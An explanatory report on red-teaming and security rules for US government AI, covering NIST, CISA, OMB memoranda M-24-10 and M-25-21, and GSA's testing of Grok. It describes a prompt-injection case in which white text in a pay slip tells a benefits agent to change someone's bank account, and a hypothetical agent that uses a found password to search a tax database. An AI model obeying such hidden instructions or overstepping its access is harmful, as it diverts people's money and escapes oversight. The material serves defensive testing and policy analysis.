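# Security rules and red-teaming for AI used by federal, state and local government

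## What AI red-teaming means and who secures government AI in the United States

Government agencies in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer residents' questions, sort applications, draft documents and, more recently, carry out tasks inside government computer systems. They buy most of the underlying models from a few companies. America.gov, the federal portal that President Donald Trump opened on 29 September 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about public services. Passport renewal and Medicare enrolment should follow later in the year, according to *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* by MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet. No statute or agency sets a common standard for testing such systems across federal, state and local government.

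Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find weaknesses before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. A red-teamer might coax a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, pose as a confused customer, or feed the system a document with orders hidden in it.

### Red-teaming as a part of software testing

Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, use a narrower definition. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa reserve the term for third-party evaluation of a system's safety and security, and treat it as part of what software engineers call testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In testing and evaluation, engineers run the system and measure what it does. In verification they check it against its specification, and in validation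 they check that it suits its users' needs. Red-teaming adds evidence of failures that somebody provoked on purpose. To learn how often a system errs in ordinary use, an agency also needs a representative sample of ordinary questions.

Usage of the term varies even within the federal government. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA, advises organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to red-team their own control measures before relying on them. A company that says it red-teamed its product may therefore mean that its own staff did the work.

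Spring and Bawa also argue that AI needs no separate testing regime, because its supposedly new problems are old ones. Software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in 1986. Car-braking software has long had to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Ordinary code is not fully predictable either. In 2021, a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing a few bytes of network traffic. They also cite Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general method can establish in advance how every program will behave.

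This is sound advice on organisation. An agency that already has people, budgets and sign-off procedures for testing software should use them for AI. The analogy with software is weaker on measurement. According to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI. Two competent testers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same product. A good result also does not last for ever. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model in which operators monitor and update AI systems continuously. Under that model, testing continues after launch.

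### Model, application and agent

Testers can target a model, an application or an agent, and a good result for one does not carry over to the others. The bare model is what a company such as Google or OpenAI trains and sells. An application is what an agency or its contractor builds on the model by adding a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user writes to it), documents to draw on and a page where the public can type. An agent can also act through tools and accounts, for instance by sending mail or changing a record. NIST, NSA and CISA describe an agent system as at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. Jennifer Franks, who directs information technology and cybersecurity work at GAO, told a webinar that the risk surface for agencies includes the model, its data, the prompts, the interfaces and downstream actions,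 MeriTalk reported.

A county benefits office might build a website chatbot on a licensed model that, in its developer's tests, refused to write phishing letters and seldom made up facts. The system prompt tells the chatbot to answer briefly and only from the office handbook, but someone uploads last year's edition. A mother of two asks whether she earns too much for food assistance. The chatbot quotes last year's limit and says she does, so she does not apply. Tests of the model alone could not have found this fault, which lies in the outdated handbook and in an instruction that leaves no room for a caution. A tester who put fifty ordinary questions to the finished application and checked the answers against current rules would probably have found it in an afternoon.

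A year later the office lets the chatbot open case files and update addresses and bank details, which makes it an agent. An applicant uploads a pay slip with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the bank account on another person's file. A caseworker wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it and may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the target is an agent. With the earlier chatbot, the same trick could have caused little worse than a strange answer to the person who tried it, but now it can divert someone's money. The office can reduce the danger without changing the model, for example by requiring a caseworker to approve any change of bank details the agent proposes.

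Hiding the line in the pay slip was an attack on the system, so that fault is a security failure. The handbook chatbot gave harmful output in ordinary use, without being attacked, which testers call a safety failure. Spring and Bawa quote NIST's definitions, in which security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage to a system, and a safe system is one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A wrong answer about food assistance only loosely counts as a safety failure under that definition, but people who test AI commonly treat wrong and harmful output as safety failures.

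NIST may build the distinction into its incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, since a technically secure system can still cause harm.

Sometimes the AI system itself gains access it shouldn't have. Suppose the county's agent, with a backlog of income checks to clear, finds an employee's password in a shared folder and uses it to search the state tax database, without being told or tricked into doing so. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish such incidents from ordinary cyberattacks by whether the AI system was the source or the target. An attack simulation might not reveal this behaviour. Testers have to give the agent a long task with real obstacles and an opportunity to overstep,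 and watch what it does.

### Who does what

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues binding instructions to federal agencies, including memoranda on buying and using AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies try out and evaluate models. FedRAMP, a federal programme, authorises cloud services for government use after a security review. The review covers the service that hosts a model, so an authorised service can still run a chatbot that misquotes the income limit.

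The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance but has no regulatory powers. CISA tests systems for bodies that want its help, including through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Spring and Bawa report that partners had begun to request such tests of language models. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps secure military and classified systems. According to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), American media reported in spring 2026 that the NSA was also testing Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its skill at finding security holes. The new Super Intelligence Force may come to matter more than any of these agencies. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, under Jay Clayton, the director of national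 intelligence, to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the public, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

States, counties and cities choose, test and switch off their own AI systems. OMB's memoranda on AI do not bind them. State legislatures can bind state agencies and, in most matters, local ones, and each government sets terms in its own contracts. CISA offers technical help to non-federal bodies, but only if they ask for it. A county with no security staff has to rely on its vendor, its state or CISA for any serious test.

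### The federal testing centre and its three names

The federal office that specialises in testing advanced AI models is a small centre inside NIST. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety". The current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" for AI in non-statutory documents. MeriTalk notes that the order's definition covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI and that agencies need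 not revise older papers. Federal documents from before and after the order therefore use different terms for the same technologies.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, an official account of its work, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. These evaluations would not catch problems such as an out-of-date benefits handbook. An agreement with GSA brings the centre somewhat closer to the systems agencies use, because NIST says it will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi.

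The centre cannot compel anybody. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in an AI policy publication, says that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to its experts. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page section on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. That halt may have been partial or short, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Transformer is campaigning for a stronger centre and picks its events accordingly, but NIST also calls the agreements voluntary, which supports the point about legal authority. A June 2026 bill text from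 the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST by statute.

### NIST's risk framework and its unfinished overlays

NIST's best-known guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions: "govern" (assigning responsibility), "map" (working out where the system will be used and who it could harm), "measure" (testing) and "manage" (acting on the results). There is no pass mark, so an agency can work through all four and still put a weak system into service. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page revised on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework, together with a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. In December 2025 NIST also released a preliminary draft that fits AI risks into its older Cybersecurity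 Framework. Wilson Elser's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), a law firm's summary, presents the draft as a common language for managers and technical staff that leaves existing security frameworks in place.

The planned control overlays are more specific. They build on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems that many organisations already use to run their security programmes. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the writers of an overlay select controls from the catalogue, modify them for a particular technology, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For the county's agent, an overlay could apply the general rule of least privilege, which gives a user only the access the job requires, by specifying which case files the agent may open and whether it may change them.

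NIST plans overlays for five uses: assistants built on language models, predictive AI (which scores or classifies, as in résumé screening), single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The project's home page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026 to change the name, lists no public draft of any overlay and no outline for chatbots or agents. In a separate draft of 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) classifies attacks on agents and the corresponding defences, and it invited comments until 18 December. The draft will give agencies a shared vocabulary, but the controls are still to come.

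### Voluntary commitments, conditions of purchase and law

NIST guidance can become binding when purchasing rules require it, even if its text doesn't change. Goodwin's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), another law firm's note, describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency whose cybersecurity framework is voluntary for most organisations. But federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP require contractors to implement NIST's SP 800-53, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out.

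Voluntary commitments, contracts and laws differ in what happens if the vendor of the county's agent refuses to let an outside team attack it. If the vendor had only made a voluntary commitment to outside testing, as developers do in their agreements with CAISI, the county could do little more than complain publicly. If the contract required the test, the county could withhold payment or cancel. But that works only if somebody thought to include the clause before signing, and if the county is a large enough customer for the vendor to care about losing. Binding law doesn't depend on either condition. A legislature can require the test of every vendor in its territory, and a regulator or court can impose penalties, provided that the law gives them that power and somebody enforces it. However, law is the slowest of the three to write and amend, which is a drawback when one year's chatbot becomes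 the next year's agent.

OMB memoranda, a fourth kind of measure, bind federal agencies but not companies. An agency head who must test a system before using it may demand the developer's help, but the developer has to provide it only if the contract says so.

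## The White House budget office's rules for AI used by federal agencies

OMB sends its instructions on AI to agency heads as numbered memoranda. The current one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), applies to every executive department and agency, including independent regulators. Its strictest rules cover only systems whose output strongly influences decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services.

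### From two categories to one

In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to write guidance on federal use of AI. OMB had still not produced any by 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 then called for minimum safeguards wherever government AI affects people's rights or safety. OMB responded with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10.

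M-24-10 defined two categories of AI. AI was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. It was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on somebody's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. Agencies had to follow nine practices for both categories, including testing under realistic conditions. Six more applied only to rights-impacting AI, including looking for discriminatory results, telling people when AI had led to a decision against them, and letting them choose a human instead where practicable. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, though OMB could grant an extension of up to a year.

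Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term, but M-24-10 stayed in force because it was also based on the two statutes. On 23 January 2025 Trump gave OMB sixty days to revise the memo, and OMB issued its replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the first memo as a White House official, and law professor Andrew Selbst compared the two texts in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). They found that the second memo was shorter, at about 9,700 words instead of 14,700, but kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public lists of AI uses and the rule that an agency must comply or stop using the AI. OMB merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". It deleted the duties to notify people of adverse AI decisions and to offer an opt-out, along with the words "equity" and "bias". It also removed election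 infrastructure and a range of education uses, such as software that detects cheating, from the list of uses it presumes need safeguards.

Friedler and Selbst cannot always tell whether OMB cut a passage to change policy or to save words, but they think the change on discrimination is probably deliberate. Agencies previously had to reduce harmful disparities whether or not they were illegal, and they read the new wording as covering only illegal discrimination.

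### How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

An agency must first determine whether M-25-21 covers a system. OMB considers no system too simple to count as AI, so old statistical methods qualify if they learn from data, but software that follows only rules written by people does not. OMB also exempts AI that is part of a national security system, which broadly means a computer system for intelligence, military command or weapons. It refers agencies to separate defence and intelligence policies for those systems. Intelligence agencies need not follow the high-impact rules for any of their systems, although OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department must follow the rules for systems that are not national security systems.

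A covered use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on civil rights or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information. Human review of the output does not by itself exempt a use. OMB does not define "principal basis", but it notes that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without the use being high-impact.

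To limit disputes over the definition, OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. They include the medically relevant functions of medical devices, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, pre-employment screening for federal jobs, and decisions on applications for critical benefits. An official who thinks that a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. This procedure is looser than the one in M-24-10, under which only the chief AI officer could set the presumption aside, and only after a documented risk assessment.

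### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment and plan for its risks;
2. complete an impact assessment, which covers the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and dates for reassessment, and which an official signs to accept the risk;
3. monitor performance and harmful effects after launch, with periodic human review where feasible;
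4. train and assess the people who operate the system;
5. keep suitable human oversight and, when practicable, build in a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
6. give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take their comments into account.

Agencies must develop tests to run before deployment, write risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and state what benefits they expect from the AI. An agency that cannot see the source code, model or data must still test the AI. It can send queries to the service and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second method relies on the vendor to run the test honestly. OMB sets no pass mark or sample size and does not say who must do the testing, so an agency's own staff or a contractor can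 do it. M-24-10 was more demanding. It called for test conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, and an agency that could not show sufficient control of the risks was not supposed to use the AI.

All of this concerns expected use. OMB does not require red-teaming. M-25-21 lists deliberate manipulation of AI among the possible sources of risk, and its monitoring practice covers security, but no provision requires an agency to attack its own system before launch. The 2024 memo didn't require this either. It only recommended that agencies defend their systems against AI-specific exploits, and encouraged them to demand red-team results in contracts for generative AI. Older rules still require an agency to authorise an information system before it operates, and a security test may take place under those rules.

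M-25-21 also weakens the review. Under M-24-10, an office that had not developed the system had to examine the impact assessment and the test results, and satisfy itself that the system worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks. M-25-21 still requires an independent reviewer, who must work inside the agency and must not have helped develop the system. But this reviewer comments on the impact assessment, which need not include the results of the pre-deployment test. The comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, who can do so despite the reviewer's objections.

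### Waivers, deadlines and publication

Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, and the officer may not delegate this power. The officer must conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The agency does not need OMB's consent, but it must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the officer must certify every year that it is still valid. Agencies can set stricter conditions. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

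Pilot projects have their own exemption. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People who encounter the AI should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so a regional office could run a year-long pilot with several thousand claimants and argue that it was limited because there are millions nationwide.

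Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met the seven practices. They must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. M-25-21 does not provide for the extensions that OMB offered in 2024, so after the deadline an agency with an unfinished assessment had to obtain a waiver, run the system as a pilot, reclassify it or switch it off.

Each agency must publish a list of its AI uses at least once a year, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this requirement. Agencies must also publish a summary, with reasons, of each waiver and each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. An agency with no waivers or decisions of this kind must say so. Agencies can keep impact assessments and test results internal.

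### A worked example: ranking benefit claims

Suppose a federal agency with a backlog of disability claims buys a model, trained on past decisions, that scores each claim by how likely it is to succeed. Examiners open the highest-scoring claims first. M-25-21 covers the model because it learned from data, but a program that only sorted claims from oldest to newest would fall outside the memo's definition of AI.

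Decisions on applications for critical benefits are on OMB's list, so the agency starts by presuming the tool is high-impact. The backlog's manager might object that the model only sets the order and an examiner decides every claim. This objection is weak, because a ten-month wait is itself a significant effect for a claimant with no income, and the score alone determines who waits. But if an official puts the objection in writing and the chief AI officer lets it stand, none of the seven practices applies, and the agency only has to publish a summary of its reasoning.

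If the chief AI officer takes that view, the agency has to test the tool. It might have the model rank 2,000 closed claims whose correct outcomes are known, and find that 60 of the 400 lowest-ranked claims were valid. OMB sets no acceptable error rate, so someone must decide whether 60 in 400 is tolerable. A colleague from another office reads the impact assessment and notes that most of the 60 had handwritten medical records, which the model read badly. The official responsible for accepting the risk sees this comment and can send the tool back, have examiners sort the handwritten claims themselves, or approve the tool anyway.

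The test could miss attempts to manipulate the scores, and the memo does not require anyone to fix this gap. A paid consultant who prepares claims might discover that certain phrases raise a claim's score and put them in every form. The 2,000 old claims would not reveal this, because their writers were not trying to raise a model's score. A red team could find such phrases by rewriting weak claims until they rose in the ranking.

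After launch, the agency must watch for changes, such as a new application form that the model misreads. If it fails to do this and has no waiver, it must stop using the tool, and examiners go back to opening the oldest claims first. Claimants at the bottom of the ranking may never learn why they waited, because in 2025 OMB dropped the requirement to notify individuals. Their right to appeal is of little use until they receive a decision.

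### Compliance since April 2026

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 AI uses, nearly 70 per cent more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a fuller count that now includes research and development. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000. Most of the uses were in pilots or not yet in service, so the April deadline did not apply to them in the same way as to tools in daily operation.

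The best evidence on high-impact uses comes from the agencies themselves. FedScoop questioned 28 agencies after 3 April for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
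|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in operation | Entries under all nine compliance headings; four other uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | 1 | All practices in place, according to the department; non-compliant uses paused or ended |
| NASA | 1 | Safeguards in place, according to a spokesperson, but the inventory showed monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
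| State | 2, after the retirement of a third | Some practices in place; no information on an appeal process |
| GSA | Not stated | No terminations, but an inventory without risk levels |

NASA's inventory contradicts its spokesperson, because independent review and monitoring are among the minimum practices. The State Department's missing appeal information is less clear-cut, since M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate". Veterans Affairs filled in the form for each of its 90 high-impact uses, which include tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams, but the entries do not show how good the tests were. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that without such measures some of the riskiest federal tools have no real oversight.

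Agencies report waivers to OMB and publish them individually, but M-25-21 does not require OMB to add them up. Anyone who wanted the total would have to check every agency's website.

*GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) describes a GAO report of 26 March 2026 that compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges identified by an expert panel. OMB had fully addressed two and partly addressed eight. GAO found no clear instructions on how to evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information, or on how to keep sensitive data separate from the broader datasets used to train models. It recommended that OMB add both. These findings do not show how agencies applied the guidance. Inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, could examine that. In 2024 OMB suggested that agencies consider giving them a seat on their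 AI governance boards, but the 2025 memo omits the suggestion.

### Why the rules survived, and why agencies apply them unevenly

Friedler and Selbst give two main reasons why a new administration kept so much of its predecessor's memo. The first is legal. The two statutes still required OMB to issue guidance, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 tied that guidance to the principles in an executive order that Trump had signed in 2020 and Biden never withdrew. The second is practical. An Interior Department official who wants to use AI to detect invasive bullfrogs cannot work out what to do from an executive order's principle that government AI should be safe and accountable. Somebody has to turn the principle into tasks that suit uses as different as detecting bullfrogs and assessing veterans' suicide risk. Friedler and Selbst call documents that do this "intermediate instruments" and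 argue that any large organisation needs them, whoever is in charge. They add in a footnote that some of the same people served in more than one administration, and that nobody would have wanted to repeat the drafting and public comment.

The legal reason explains why OMB had to issue a memo, but not why it kept the rule that agencies must comply or stop using the AI. The practical argument explains more of that decision. Friedler has an interest in the first memo's reputation, but anyone can check the continuity by comparing the two texts.

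Because the rules must be general, they leave agencies a great deal of discretion. OMB has one technical office for thousands of uses, and health officials know more about medical AI than OMB does. Its requirements therefore deal mainly with procedure, which it can check without expert knowledge, and leave the judgement of results to the agency. Friedler and Selbst see good reasons for this, but they also warn that vague wording lets staff claim to have reduced a risk while doing little about it. Canadian agencies instead answer a standard questionnaire that yields a risk score, which determines the safeguards and the rank of the official who must approve the system. They also publish the completed assessments, so outsiders can compare them.

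In 2025 FedScoop found that most federal agencies said they followed OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but that they applied it differently and varied in how closely they followed the risk practices. Differences in the number of high-impact uses prove little on their own, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and should have more such uses than the Labor Department. But differences in agencies' work don't excuse GSA's failure to label its uses at all.

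OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants, or quality control before a job offer, probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Both positions can hold only if such AI is not a "principal basis" for the hiring decision, a term OMB does not define. That may be true of a tool that checks a file for missing documents, but it is much less plausible for one that ranks 900 applicants when the hiring manager reads only the first 30 files. Under M-25-21 each agency makes this judgment for itself. An agency that wants to use a tool has an incentive to judge it not high-impact, because it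 then avoids the seven tasks required for high-impact AI.

### Who can enforce the memo

OMB can call for an agency's records and examine them in periodic reviews, but M-25-21 contains no penalty for an agency that ignores it. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance but is also responsible for promoting AI, and OMB wants the officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals. Shutting down a popular tool therefore conflicts with the officer's duty to promote AI. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, extends the rules to vendors by requiring contracts to secure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses.

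A member of the public cannot sue under the memo itself. In a footnote, OMB limits the memo to what agencies themselves do with AI and adds that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The disability claimant at the bottom of the ranking could not win a case just by showing that the agency had skipped the test. She could still use the benefit programme's ordinary appeals or sue under a statute that gives her rights, such as a ban on discrimination, and her lawyer might offer the missing test as evidence in that suit. The footnote also provides that if a court blocks one part of the memo, the rest stays in force, so OMB evidently expected a possible court challenge.

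## The General Services Administration's tests of Grok

OMB's rules apply to particular uses of AI, and each agency does its own testing. But many agencies buy the same few models, and in 2025 GSA began testing those models centrally while it negotiated prices for them. Its testing of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best documented case of a federal agency red-teaming a model it was about to offer to other agencies. The public evidence comes mostly from interviews with officials, short agency statements and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

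### Three system prompts and a safety board

GSA opened USAi in August 2025 so that federal staff could try out models before their agencies bought them. The platform grew out of GSAi, a chatbot for GSA's own employees. At launch it offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. GSA chooses the models. Before offering one, it tests the model's safety (for example, whether it produces hate speech), tests how well it answers questions, and runs a red-team exercise. Administrators at other agencies can look up the results, and an agency that likes a model can buy it on the ordinary federal marketplace.

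Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained the red-teaming in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers first run a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves "in a neutral fashion". They then test it with a system prompt, and finally with a "negative", or hostile, system prompt. GSA approves models by family, so Whitman planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then ask a safety board whether the family met its standards.

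A model can do well in one of these conditions and badly in another. Suppose testers put 200 provocative questions to two models and count the hateful or dangerous replies. With an ordinary system prompt, each model gives 3 such replies. With no system prompt, the first gives 12 and the second 30. With a hostile prompt, the first gives 40 and the second 170. Testers who tried only the ordinary prompt would rate the models equal, because its instruction to be polite and factual hides the second model's weaker training.

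The relevant figure depends on the deployment. The 3 mostly applies to an agency whose contractor writes a good prompt and guards it. The 30 applies when a programmer connects the model to a records system without writing any instructions. The 170 applies when somebody edits the prompt badly, as had apparently just happened at xAI. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X, Musk's social network, after an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims was added to its system prompt. xAI later removed the instruction, apologised and blamed an update to its code.

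Results from the hostile condition are the hardest to interpret because operators pay for a model that follows instructions, so a high count partly measures obedience. A police trainer who wants realistic samples of extremist propaganda might even prefer the second model. Whitman gave no pass mark, which left the judgement to the board. GSA reached Grok 3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it tested roughly what a government customer of Azure would get. It could not fully recreate the chatbot on X, which ran with xAI's own instructions.

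### The ViolentUTF tool

FedScoop found a tool called ViolentUTF-API in GSA's public code repository. A user affiliated with GSA was working on it and on a related project that refers to GSAi. GSA did not answer questions about whether it used other red-teaming platforms, so it is unclear how much of the Grok testing used this tool.

Nguyen (2025), the federal employee who developed the tool, argues in a short paper, *Demo*, that existing red-teaming software shuts out people who understand real-world harm but cannot program, such as ethicists and compliance officers. Microsoft's PyRIT, which automates sequences of attacks, and Nvidia's Garak, which scans a model for known weaknesses, both require coding. ViolentUTF lets testers use both through a web page. A tester chooses a model, a set of attack prompts, a "converter" that alters the prompts (by encoding the text, for instance) and a method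 of scoring the replies. The software then runs the campaign and logs the results. A tester following Whitman's method could repeat the same campaign under each of the three system prompts, and any large difference in the scores would then come from the system prompt.

Nguyen writes that a large government department was using ViolentUTF on its flagship language-model product, but doesn't name the department or the product, or give any results from that work. In the published demonstration, Nguyen instead asked 21 models multiple-choice questions about fictional employees and how likely they were to obey security rules. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got about 51 per cent right. The test measured reasoning about people, so it isn't evidence of how well a government chatbot resists attack.

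### From a missing listing to a 42-cent deal

GSA and xAI were in contact before the July scandal. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites one source who described a meeting on 4 June. A service agreement on the website of Carahsoft, a reseller of government technology, included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In July xAI announced Grok for Government, a set of products for US agencies, and a place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. Agencies buy from this catalogue on terms GSA has already negotiated.

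By mid-August Carahsoft listed xAI's products only for state and local customers, and USAi had opened without Grok. Wired, citing unnamed sources, reported that GSA had planned a deal like those with OpenAI and Anthropic but dropped it over the antisemitic remarks. GSA did not confirm this, and told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

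Outsiders had little information for judging Grok 4. According to Fortune (2025), xAI had released it without publishing a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

In September GSA announced a deal after all. The offer, valid until March 2027, gave any federal agency Grok 4 and a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, for 42 cents over 18 months. In its announcement, GSA stressed the low price and the engineers xAI would lend to agencies, but did not mention the safety tests. The offer included an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP, which suggests that the basic version had not yet been through that security review.

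This account of GSA's tests between July and September comes from one unnamed GSA official, quoted in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The AI safety team, helped by data scientists from the chief data officer's office, analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4. It tried to reproduce the July failures, looked for systematic bias and searched for the root cause. The team passed its results to the chief data officer's office, which concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines.

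Whether the team reproduced the failures is not public, and neither are the guidelines' requirements. It is also unclear who made the decision. In August Whitman had said that a safety board would judge the model family, but in September the official named the chief data officer's office, which Whitman also headed and whose staff had helped with the tests. The deal included Grok 4 Fast, but the official mentioned tests of only Grok 3 and Grok 4. If GSA approved Grok 4 Fast as part of the model family, it assumed that a faster, cheaper model would behave like the others.

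Grok went on sale, but according to *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, a press report published after the deal, GSA had not added it to USAi because internal safety testing was still going on.

### The warnings reported in February 2026

On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* described an internal GSA report that contradicted the impression left by the September deal. People familiar with the matter said that a GSA team studying AI had warned top agency officials about Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that these problems went beyond rare cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

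The two findings may be compatible, because Grok 4 could have stayed within the guidelines with a sensible system prompt and failed without one. The word "unguarded" suggests this, as does the three-prompt method, which should expose such a gap. If so, the September verdict was incomplete, because an agency that bought Grok would also need to know how much the model's compliance depended on the agency's own instructions.

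The Journal's sources also said that officials had recently told GSA staff to put xAI's logo on USAi. The logo appeared on the site but the model did not, mainly because of safety concerns, according to the sources. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, responded that GSA had "followed established procedures" and maintained its "determination to keep it on schedule", presumably meaning the Multiple Award Schedule. He did not dispute that the internal report existed.

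Concerns at the NSA and the Pentagon went back further. The Journal attributes all of the following to unnamed people:

| Source of the concern | When | Reported concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | November 2024 | A classified review found security concerns with Grok that other models did not raise | Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok |
| Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | Biden administration | Training data hard to trace, weak guardrails, too little red-teaming by xAI | The office declined to pursue Grok |
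| Pentagon's responsible-AI team | Before mid-February 2026 | Safety problems, and doubts about fit with government ethics and standards | Memos went up the chain of command; the team's head, Matthew Johnson, resigned |
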